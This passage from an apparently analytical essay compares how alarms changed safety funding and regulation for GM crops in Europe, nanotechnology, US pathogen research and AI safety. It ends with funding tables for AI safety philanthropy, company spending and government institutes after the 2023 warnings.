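Even this experiment could detect only a large effect. In the control group, 44 per cent of the females had mammary tumours. By the standard calculation, two groups of 50 give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if the true rate in the second group is about 72 per cent. With ten rats in each group, as in Séralini's study, almost every treated rat would need to have a tumour for the same chance of detection. Toxicologists usually solve this problem by giving animals huge doses of a chemical, but too much maize would unbalance a rat's diet. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a weak poison present in small amounts would probably go unnoticed. Although G-TwYST was a good test of Séralini's alarming claim, it could easily have missed a smaller risk from GM maize.

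To look for earlier warning signs, researchers in the French study fed each of eight diets to 30 male and 30 female rats and searched their blood, urine and organs for biological markers of harm (*Large scale studies of the influence of GMO-based corn diet*). They found none that they could link to either maize, according to *MON 810 and NK603 GM Maize* (2018), a summary by the research institute INRAE.

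Critics suspected that the EU wanted reassurance. Meunier objects that the coordinators of GRACE and G-TwYST had both worked with a scientific institute whose members included many agricultural companies. The campaign group Testbiotech examined six EU projects with a combined budget of about €20 million and found that five of the coordinators had strong ties to organisations close to the industry. It also argued that GRACE's raw data showed changes in the rats' pancreases and blood sugar, which the project's coordinator denied. Testbiotech adds in *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603* that many newer crops tolerate several weedkillers and also produce insecticides, so a result for one maize is weak evidence about them.

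The last objection is the strongest. The conflicts of interest are a reason to check the work, and the projects made checking easier by publishing their data and letting critics comment on the plans. But the question was chosen more because of a newspaper controversy than because of any scientific reason to expect that this maize caused cancer. Critics had made much the same complaint about the recombinant DNA tests.

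The projects also disagreed with their sponsor's policy. In 2013 the Commission had made a 90-day rat study compulsory for every new GM food crop and promised to review the rule in 2016 in light of new evidence, including GRACE's. In *Animal Feeding Studies for GMO Risk Assessment* (2018), the GRACE and G-TwYST researchers concluded that such studies add very little when nobody has identified a particular hazard. They recommended ending the requirement, partly to spare the animals.

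The rule was still in force years later. *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 94804*, which EFSA's experts published in 2024, reports that they saw no need for animal tests on this maize, but that the company had supplied a 90-day study of 96 rats because the law required one. Kuran and Sunstein warned about lasting rules of this kind. The rule is not quite symbolic, since it makes companies test something, but it takes up toxicologists' time for little gain in safety.

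### Companies and field trials leave

GM crops provide clearer evidence of relocation than gene splicing does. Companies and institutes notified the EU of about 250 planned field trials in 1997, and the annual number had fallen by roughly three-quarters by 2001. In a survey for the European Commission published in 2003, 61 per cent of the private companies that replied had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years.

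Most of this work seems to have stopped rather than moved abroad. American regulators authorised about a thousand field trials in 1998 and about the same number in 2001. That number should have risen noticeably if European companies had shifted their trials to the United States, although one American permit can cover many sites, so the count may miss some of the change.

Some GM research moved from Europe to the United States. The Swiss company Syngenta announced in 2004 that it would transfer GM research from England to North Carolina. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF said it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It closed sites in Germany and Sweden, stopped developing crops intended only for European farmers and cut about 140 jobs in Europe. The company said that many consumers, farmers and politicians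 in Europe did not accept the technology. It had waited about 14 years for permission to grow a GM potato for industrial starch, received it in 2010 and sold very little of the crop. But BASF kept research centres in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium.

The cost of approval is a less convincing reason for moving. In a 2011 survey for the industry, the consultancy Phillips McDougall found that large companies spent an average of $136 million to discover, develop and gain approval for a new GM trait. About $35 million of that went on safety tests and regulatory paperwork in all the countries concerned. A company that wants to sell grain to Europe must meet European requirements wherever its laboratory is, so moving to North Carolina does not save it that money. The move does bring it closer to farmers who will buy the seed and take it away from activists who might trample the trial plots. High approval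 costs also favour large companies over universities and small breeders, much as the CT scare favoured established manufacturers.

Relocation made safety research in Europe more awkward. NK603 had EU approval as food and feed but not as a crop, so Steinberg and colleagues grew their maize at a university in Ontario, Canada, and sent almost 16 tons of it to Germany by air. The stored maize attracted moths, which the team had to kill with gas, and later mice. The team still completed its study, but research on how a GM crop affects European soil or insects cannot be done in Canada.

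### Gene editing and the rules of 2026

Since 2012 breeders have been able to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to make small changes without adding genes from another species. Some of the resulting plants could have arisen through ordinary breeding, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the 2001 GM law covered them. A breeder who changed a single letter of a plant's DNA therefore faced much the same approval process as one who added a bacterial gene.

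The EU relaxed this in 2026. On 17 June the Parliament adopted a regulation on "new genomic techniques", following a provisional deal with national governments in December 2025. The law divides plants made with these techniques into two categories (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). The first is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, they treat it like any other crop. Plants with larger or more complex changes go into the second category and still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules.

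At the Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter the easier category, however small the genetic change, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. There is a scientific case for this exception as well as a political one, although it looks inconsistent in a law meant to judge plants by their genetic make-up. The British field trials had found that a crop's effect on wildlife depended on the weedkiller used with it.

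The regulation will apply two years after it enters into force, so 2028 at the earliest. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route. The EU took about 25 years to loosen the 2001 law for some plants, roughly ten times as long as the NIH took with recombinant DNA. European supermarkets, organic farmers and green parties all had reasons to keep the rules strict.

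### Nanotechnologists fear a repeat

Nanotechnology interested chemists and manufacturers because familiar substances behave differently as very small particles. Gold becomes a catalyst, for example, and copper becomes transparent. Small size may also let particles enter cells or pass from the blood into the brain, so scientists could not assume that a material was safe just because larger pieces of it were.

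Few members of the public were worried about nanotechnology. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering commissioned a survey for their 2004 report *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* and found that only 29 per cent of British adults had heard of it. American polls later in the decade found that about seven in ten people had heard little or nothing about it. There had been some alarming publicity, including a 2002 thriller about swarms of tiny robots and a campaign group's call for a moratorium, but nothing like the outcry over GM food.

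Scientists and officials worried that nanotechnology could face the same public backlash as GM crops. In 2003 Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University in Texas, warned Congress of this and urged it to fund research on the technology's risks early. The Dutch science scholar Arie Rip studied such beliefs in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). He found that people in the field often told one another that the public is first enthusiastic about a new technology and then disgusted by it, and cited GM crops as proof. They had little evidence that the public was turning against nanotechnology, and Rip called their attitude "nanophobia-phobia", a fear of public fear.

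Their theory may have been wrong about the public but still useful. Like the utilities that founded INPO, nanotechnologists who feared the public had a reason to deal with hazards early. But people who mainly fear the public may spend the money on persuading it. The Royal Society report instead made technical recommendations: regulators should treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, manufacturers should keep loose particles out of the environment until more was known, and a research centre should be set up to study their risks, at £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years. The British government declined to set up the centre, which it could do with little political risk because the public was not alarmed. In 2007 its own science advisers found that it had been spending only about £600,000 a year on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials.

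The United States did more. Its National Nanotechnology Initiative, founded in 2001, coordinates the work of federal agencies but has no research budget of its own and cannot tell them what to study. A 2003 law required it to set priorities, and from the 2005 budget year agencies reported their spending on environmental, health and safety research separately. *Nanotechnology* (2008), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, attributes the separate reporting to growing concern about the risks. In 2006 the agencies reported spending $37.7 million on safety research, or 2.9 per cent of a total of about $1.3 billion. By 2010 the figure was $90 million, about 5 per cent of the total, according to a second GAO review in 2012. The Initiative's reports put safety spending slightly above $100 million in 2012.

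So safety spending and its share of the total both rose while most people remained unaware of the technology. Concern in Congress helped. A group of senators complained that safety research was getting too little attention and money, in a letter summarised in Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI*. New findings also gave agencies a reason to spend. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh reported that long, stiff carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage when injected into mice, while short or tangled ones did not. Manufacturers can act on such a result by choosing a safer shape. It is impossible to say how much of the growth in spending came from the memory of GM crops and how much from discoveries like this one.

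### What counts as safety research

The American figures were also partly wrong. GAO's auditors read the descriptions of 119 projects that five agencies had labelled as safety research in 2006 and decided that 22 of them, worth about $7 million, were mainly about something else. Many were attempts to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect dangerous chemicals, which may protect people but does not show whether nanoparticles are harmful.

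The reporting system had no obvious place for research on cleaning up pollution, and nobody had told agencies how to divide a project that served two purposes, so officials chose the nearest heading. GAO did not accuse anyone of cheating. Some relevant research also went uncounted. The NIH did not count its studies of drug delivery with nanoparticles as safety research because safety was not their main aim, even though they also show how the particles behave in the body.

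The problem remained in 2010, when GAO could not tell whether safety was the main focus of 18 per cent of the projects it reviewed. The table shows how the totals change when the doubtful projects are excluded. The 2010 figures assume that the doubtful projects were of average size and that the projects GAO reviewed were typical.

| | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported safety spending | $37.7 million | $90 million |
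| Reported safety share | 2.9% | About 5% |
| Spending without doubtful projects | About $31 million | About $74 million |
| Share without doubtful projects | About 2.4% | About 4% |

The correction lowers the amounts, but spending still rises about 2.4 times because a similar fraction was doubtful in both years. If the agencies had labelled everything correctly in 2006 and become careless by 2010, real spending would have risen from $37.7 million to $74 million, slightly less than double. Funding figures can therefore overstate the amount of safety work and still show the trend fairly accurately, as long as the mislabelled share stays about the same.

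After an alarm, it is risky to assume that reported safety spending reflects the amount of safety research. When legislators start asking how much an agency or company spends on safety, managers have a reason to apply that label to work they were already doing, so reported spending can rise without any new experiments. Comparisons between countries or companies are also unreliable because one may count research on cleaning up pollution as safety research and another may not.

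A stricter definition of safety research can change the spending figure more than any correction of errors. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, counted only work that was highly relevant to the risks and arrived at about $13 million for 2006. That would make the safety share about 1 per cent, a third of the official figure for the same agencies in the same year. Neither figure is simply false, because a study of how particles move through water, for example, may or may not count as highly relevant. But comparing the strict figure for one year with the official figure for a later one would show a large increase even if nothing had changed. The errors GAO found were not apparent from the agencies' budget totals, and finding them meant going through abstracts and grant applications one at a time.

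## Research on dangerous pathogens since 2001

The nanotechnology auditors had to decide which projects counted as safety research. That decision is harder for work on dangerous pathogens, the germs that cause diseases such as anthrax and plague, because one project can both protect and endanger the public. A laboratory that tests an anthrax vaccine has to keep live anthrax bacteria, which could infect its staff or be stolen. After 2001, fear of a biological attack brought American scientists billions of dollars for such work. Later alarms were about the laboratories themselves, and led the government to halt some of the research it had funded.

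Biodefence means preparing for an attack, for example with vaccines, detectors and stockpiles of drugs. Biosafety means keeping germs from infecting laboratory staff or escaping by accident, while biosecurity means keeping them from thieves and saboteurs. Biosafety research is technical safety work, unlike most biodefence research, although a vaccine developed for biodefence can also protect the people who study the disease.

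### Money after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, shortly after the 11 September attacks, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in the 2001 budget year to an estimated $7.6 billion in 2005. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a branch of the NIH. The table uses figures from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

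| NIAID budget, millions of dollars | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence | 42 | 1,162 | 1,658 |
| Everything else | 1,999 | 2,445 | 2,646 |
| Biodefence share | 2% | 32% | 39% |

The letters were a real attack, so some increase would have made sense even if the public had stayed calm. But officials also prepared for diseases the attacker had not used. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, list $120 million for expanding production of one smallpox vaccine, although nobody had caught smallpox naturally since 1977. Mark Wheelis, a biological weapons specialist at the University of California at Davis, thought people greatly overestimated the threat of a mass-casualty attack.

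Sell and Watson put total civilian biodefence funding at $78.8 billion for the budget years 2001 to 2014, including the amount requested for 2014. They count any programme with a significant biodefence purpose, so the total includes grants that help hospitals cope with all kinds of disaster. Programmes with no other purpose received $13.9 billion, or 18 per cent. Some of the others would probably have existed without the 2001 anthrax letters, so the total overstates how much was spent because of fear of attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which wanted more international cooperation, calculated that less than 2 per cent of federal bioweapons-related funding since 2001 had gone to preventing attacks.

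### More laboratories, and nobody counting them

Laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), much like the containment levels for recombinant DNA. BSL-3 laboratories handle germs that cause serious airborne diseases, such as tuberculosis, and BSL-4 laboratories handle the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola. With its new money, NIAID planned two large national laboratories, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas, and a network of at least 14 smaller ones.

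The United States had two BSL-4 laboratories before 1990 and 15 by 2007, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Dingell Uneasy About Biosafety Labs' Proliferation* (2007). This growth began in the 1990s, and the anthrax letters accelerated it. BSL-3 laboratories were harder to count. In 2007 GAO asked 12 federal agencies about them and found that none had the job of tracking the national total. GAO concluded that no agency was therefore responsible for determining the risks of the expansion, according to The Scientist's *Congress admits biosafety gaps*.

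In 2009 GAO recommended that the president's national security adviser choose a single body to assess how many of these laboratories the country needed and their combined risks. Three years later, the adviser's staff replied that this would not be a good use of national security resources. GAO's web page for *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented. GAO still had no reliable total for *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), so it used the number of laboratories registered to work with certain listed pathogens, which had risen from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010.

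GAO argued that this growth necessarily raised the national risk of an accident. If each of N laboratories has the same small chance p of a serious accident in a year, then

expected accidents per year = N × p

If each laboratory had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a figure used only for illustration, 1,362 laboratories would have about 1.36 serious accidents a year and 1,495 would have about 1.50. The White House science office disagreed that the risk had increased. It could be right if the new laboratories were much safer and took over work from older ones, but the average chance of an accident per laboratory would have to fall by about 9 per cent to offset the growth in their number.

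New buildings also have faults. At a recently built BSL-4 laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, construction workers on the next site cut a grounding cable, and nobody noticed until the power failed. No germs escaped. Local building codes did not require anyone to check the cable, and the United States had no building standards specific to such laboratories.

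The expansion may also have made another attack easier. Federal investigators concluded that the anthrax in the letters had come from a government laboratory, and blamed an Army biodefence scientist who died before he could stand trial. By the end of 2012 the government had approved more than 13,000 people to work with listed pathogens. It screened them more carefully than before 2001, but a larger workforce still gives more people the chance to do what that scientist allegedly did. Funding prompted by fear of attack probably also increased the number of accidents, though the records are too poor to show by how much.

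### The microbiologists' complaint

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter from more than 750 microbiologists to the director of the NIH. The letter's organiser, Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, argued that biodefence was drawing money, institutions and researchers away from other work on microbes. The signatories compared NIAID grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned likely biological weapons had risen from 33 to 497. Grants for the microbes that biologists use to study basic cell processes had fallen by 41 per cent, from 490 to 289, and those for other disease-causing microbes by 27 per cent, from 627 to 457. According to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*, 77 NIH staff scientists added their support.

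NIAID replied within two weeks that the signatories had counted grants from only four review panels, while as many as 30 had been reviewing grants on how bacteria function. It also objected that their later period was eight months shorter than the earlier one. The second objection is correct, but the shorter period explains only part of the decline. If grants had continued at the same monthly rate for those eight months, the two falls would still have been about 32 and 16 per cent.

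NIAID's budget is better evidence for its position. Its spending outside biodefence grew by 32 per cent between 2001 and 2005, while the NIH's whole budget outside biodefence grew by 31 per cent. If biodefence had taken money from NIAID's other research, spending on that research should have grown more slowly than the NIH's. NIAID added that the Bush administration would have given the new money to another agency if the NIH had not received it, so microbiologists could not have used it for other purposes.

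Both sides may have been right, because NIAID's total covers much besides bacteria, including most of the NIH's research on AIDS, and could grow by a third while one field shrank. NIAID's own count of research grants outside biodefence also fell after 2003, from 3,478 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. NIAID blamed the fall on the rising cost of each grant while its budget was nearly flat. Its answer about staff was weaker: it said that researchers who moved into biodefence still contributed to knowledge about infectious disease, but gave no figure for how many had moved.

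The dispute is therefore modest evidence of crowding out in basic microbiology, but it provides no evidence of crowding out in safety work because neither side counted grants for preventing laboratory accidents.

### The cost of the security rules

The government had begun restricting access to pathogens before the anthrax letters of 2001. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used fake letterhead to buy plague bacteria by mail. No law prevented him from owning them, and he was convicted of fraud. Congress then ordered the CDC to list the most dangerous pathogens, known as select agents. From 1997, laboratories that sent or received select agents had to register. Morse recalls in *Pathogen Security* (2015) that when the FBI asked in 2001 which laboratories had anthrax, the CDC could name only those that had sent or received it since 1997.

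Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 closed that gap. Anyone who possessed a listed pathogen had to register, accept inspections and submit staff names and fingerprints for security checks. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the government expected the rules to cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400. About 40 per cent of researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research money for the required security upgrades.

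The rules also hindered research on valley fever, a lung disease that strikes about 50,000 Americans a year and is caused by a fungus that was on the list. According to The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research*, hospital laboratories in Arizona began destroying patients' samples to avoid the paperwork, and a local specialist who relied on those samples could not continue his study of an epidemic.

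Dias and colleagues attempted a more systematic test in a 2010 paper in the journal PNAS. They counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola, excluding reviews and other papers that the rules would not have affected, and divided the number by the research funding recorded in two databases, one from the NIH and one from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that was not on the list. Morse gives their results:

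| Papers per $1 million | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that the price of research had risen perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. But *Klebsiella* papers became more expensive as well, without the rules. Dividing by that increase leaves a smaller effect:

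anthrax: (17/3) ÷ (26/17) ≈ 3.7

Ebola: (14/6) ÷ (26/17) ≈ 1.5

Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse, who worked at the CDC and had helped to draft the original framework, points out that the study did not account for a change in the kind of research or for the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research also grew very quickly, and a laboratory that has just received a large grant may spend years hiring and buying equipment before it publishes much. *Klebsiella* researchers had no comparable increase, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the funding. Since the alarm produced both, the study is better evidence about the effect of the alarm as a whole than about the rules alone.

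The researchers Casman's team interviewed blamed the rules. Some said their work took twice as long and money for experiments was going to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said getting permission to enter a high-containment laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998 but now took newcomers six to nine months, although the Army had added its own requirements.

In other respects the field grew. Dias and colleagues found more papers each year, more authors and more collaboration between institutions, though newcomers to anthrax and Ebola research were also more likely to leave. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but fewer joint papers on anthrax. The decline in joint anthrax papers was in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which makes the security rules a less obvious cause.

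A study of papers per dollar cannot show whether the rules were worthwhile, because a laboratory that hires a guard may publish less but also lose fewer samples. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. Nobody has comparable records from before the rules, and a determined attacker could still collect many of the listed germs from nature. In a later survey of researchers, 93 per cent agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no attack, and it relied on its existing biosafety laws instead of passing new security laws.

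### Pauses and bans

The letters also made people more worried about what scientists might publish. In February 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that they had unexpectedly made a lethal mousepox virus. Harris, Acton and Lin observe in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that few people outside science might have noticed the report if the attacks had not followed seven months later. Critics came to call research that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities "gain-of-function" research.

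The outcry over engineered bird flu in 2011 led to the first long halt in the research. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium, which was extended to about a year. A government advisory board had asked two teams to leave details out of their papers, but it later accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, federal agencies wrote rules for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

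The next halt followed real accidents. In June and July 2014 the CDC disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain of bird flu. It suspended shipments from its high-containment laboratories, and GAO again called oversight of such laboratories fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily.

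The existing controversy over bird flu explains the target of that pause better than the accidents at the CDC do. Staff there had failed to kill ordinary anthrax before handing it to colleagues and had mixed up flu samples, but neither mistake involved an attempt to make a germ more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Only a handful of projects went through this review in the following years.

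COVID-19 turned a specialist dispute into a political one. Some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, while others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy and gave universities a year to prepare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) justified the order by saying that earlier policies lacked enforcement and that laboratory incidents had probably caused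 both COVID-19 and the 1977 flu epidemic.

The replacement policy took more than 14 months. The science office approved it on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Earlier rules covered a limited list of pathogens. The new policy starts from the possible consequences of an experiment, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, and also restricts work with certain foreign partners.

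*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, gives more detail on the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that might make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. An independent committee, not the agency paying for the work, will review doubtful cases. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days, until November 2026, to publish detailed guidance. The government would need a new law to control privately funded research.

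### The accident rate

Whether such pauses are justified depends partly on how often laboratory workers infect themselves. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the rate from reports to the government. BSL-3 laboratories had four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infection with an enhanced flu virus would start a pandemic at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives each such laboratory roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic in any year. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu teams, replied that, given the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam, such an accident was likely to happen there less than once in 33 billion years.

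Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate, once in 10,000 years, is still more than a million times Fouchier's. Fouchier's figure resembles the one for nuclear accidents that the Atomic Energy Commission was too embarrassed to publish in the 1960s. But four infections are little evidence for a forecast, and most of the laboratories in those reports were not studying flu.

During the pause, the NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, about $1.1 million to weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Gryphon could not confidently estimate the absolute frequency of accidents because researchers had collected too little data on human error in biological laboratories, so the firm had to use error rates from other industries.

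The accident reports that the security rules require are useful but incomplete. Laboratories submitted 639 reports of possible releases of listed pathogens between 2004 and 2010, and 11 workers became infected. But in 2007, laboratories working with unlisted pathogens, which then included the SARS virus, did not have to report mishaps. Calculating an accident rate also requires the number of laboratories or the hours people work in them, and GAO had found that nobody in government knew how many laboratories there were.

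The federal government publishes no total for spending on biosafety research, so nobody can calculate what share of spending goes to safety. In Sell and Watson's tables, the only programmes devoted solely to biodefence that mention biological safety are Defense Department projects to secure germs and detect disease in other countries. One received $550 million up to 2009, and a successor with wider aims received $1.2 billion from 2010 to 2014. The tables do not show how much of this paid for research, and locks and training probably took much of it. In 2016 GAO made 33 recommendations on laboratory safety policies and inspections, and most of the departments concerned agreed, but better supervision does not by itself show which precautions work.

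Supporters of the pauses can argue that if nobody knows the accident rate and the worst accident could kill millions, it seems sensible to stop the few experiments that could cause it. Stopping them also fits Rozell's advice to prefer inherently safer techniques, since a laboratory cannot leak a virus it has not made. The White House adds that researchers themselves had not acknowledged the dangers. This charge has some force, because the flu researchers paused only after a public outcry.

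Opponents reply that the pauses stopped useful work and did nothing to make laboratories safer. The NIH soon had to exempt several projects from the 2014 pause, including studies of MERS that scientists needed for testing vaccines and drugs. In 2025 it suspended 40 projects, and 虎嗅网 reports that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects remained suspended under the 2026 policy. NTI, a non-profit that works to prevent biological and nuclear catastrophes, welcomed parts of the 2025 order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* but warned that the order threatened research that protects Americans. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the 2026 policy will discourage all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, fears that its vague wording could make it either too strict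 or too lax.

There is a good case for pausing a small number of experiments on viruses that could spread around the world, but a poor one for pausing work on tuberculosis. Neither pause would repair a ventilation system or teach a technician how to kill anthrax reliably. During the pause from 2014 to 2017, the government had time to study how accidents happen, but it mainly wrote a procedure for reviewing proposals.

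In August 2026 NIH proposed a biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar (NIH, 2026). It would cover all biological hazards, not only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. It would relax the requirements for low-risk work and strengthen the local committees that review experiments. The public had until 19 October to comment. The committees would still have to decide which precautions each experiment needs, with little evidence on how often those precautions fail.

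## Artificial intelligence: money and staff after the warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The proposal resembled the earlier pauses in pathogen research, and the letter listed gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had already paused. The signatories wanted companies to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with outside experts checking compliance. They also wanted governments to provide "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, but the companies did not pause.

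The second warning, on 30 May, was a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). As with gene splicing in 1974, some of the people who raised the alarm were doing the work themselves. But unlike Berg's committee, which had told scientists which experiments to put off, the signatories of 2023 asked for no specific action.

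The public was becoming more worried too. In August 2023 the Pew Research Center (2023) found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 38 per cent in December 2022. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The rise was probably not due to chance, because the share who were more concerned had hardly changed the year before and the 2023 survey had 11,201 respondents, according to Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023). Pew asked about AI in daily life, so respondents may have been worried about anything from lost jobs to bad customer service. The Center for AI Safety cited another poll, in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

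These polls cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Many people used a capable AI system for the first time that winter and might have become uneasy without reading any open letter.

### Where the money came from

People in the field use "AI safety" to mean work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. This includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, as well as policy research, training courses and campaigning. The table therefore includes much that is not technical safety work.

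| | Philanthropy | Companies | Governments | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.6 million | $0.7 million | Not counted | 30 to 50 |
| 2022 | $119 million | No estimate | No estimate | 400 |
| 2023 | About $80 million | About $32 million | £100 million pledged (UK), $10 million (US) | No estimate |
| 2025 | About $550 million | About $45 million | £66 million (UK institute) | 1,100 |
| 2026, expected | About $1.8 billion | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

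The figures for 2015 show what organisations explicitly working on the danger of human extinction from AI spent that year. The later philanthropic figures count grants in the year donors made them, even if the recipients spent the money over several years, which can badly distort the total for a single year. Donors' grants for 2017 come to about $43 million, but $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI. A forecast put actual spending that year at about $9 million.

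The 2025 figure is the total for eight funders in a survey compiled in August 2026. Many of the amounts are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about $400 million, or nearly three-quarters of the total. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its technical safety team gave out about $140 million that year, so only about a third of its AI safety money clearly went to technical work.

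The survey's figures for 2026, which total $1.8 billion, are projections. They include $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Longview figure is simply double the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year. The total could fall well short if a donor changes its mind or takes longer to choose projects.

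The figures for company spending are the least certain. The 2023 estimate is the probable number of safety staff at four companies multiplied by twice their salaries, to allow for other costs. The 2025 figure uses the same cost per person for 85 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither properly accounts for the computing power that researchers use to train, run and study AI models, which can cost far more than their salaries.

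Companies also began giving money to outside researchers after the warnings. In October 2023 an industry group that included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic announced a $10 million safety fund, and in December OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants.

### What governments paid for

The British government acted first, announcing £100 million on 24 April 2023 for a taskforce on large general-purpose AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and is now called the AI Security Institute. It tests leading models before companies release them and studies how to make them safer. The institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

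In June 2025 the government pledged it £240 million, Out-Law News reported, enough to cover more than three and a half years at that rate. In October 2026, as concern was growing again, the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The institute is the clearest case of public money creating jobs for people who do technical safety work. Yet the UK government also wanted it to reassure people. When the government announced a £5 million research fund in March 2025, it said the work would raise public confidence in AI and so lead more businesses to adopt the technology. Research funded for that reason can still be useful, as Rasmussen's reactor study showed.

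Other governments spent less. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, set aside $20 million for AI safety over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. Canada committed about US$36.5 million to its institute, whose research programme had sixteen projects by February 2026 (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One of the newest is developing statistics for failures so rare that ordinary tests never catch them, a problem familiar from nuclear power.

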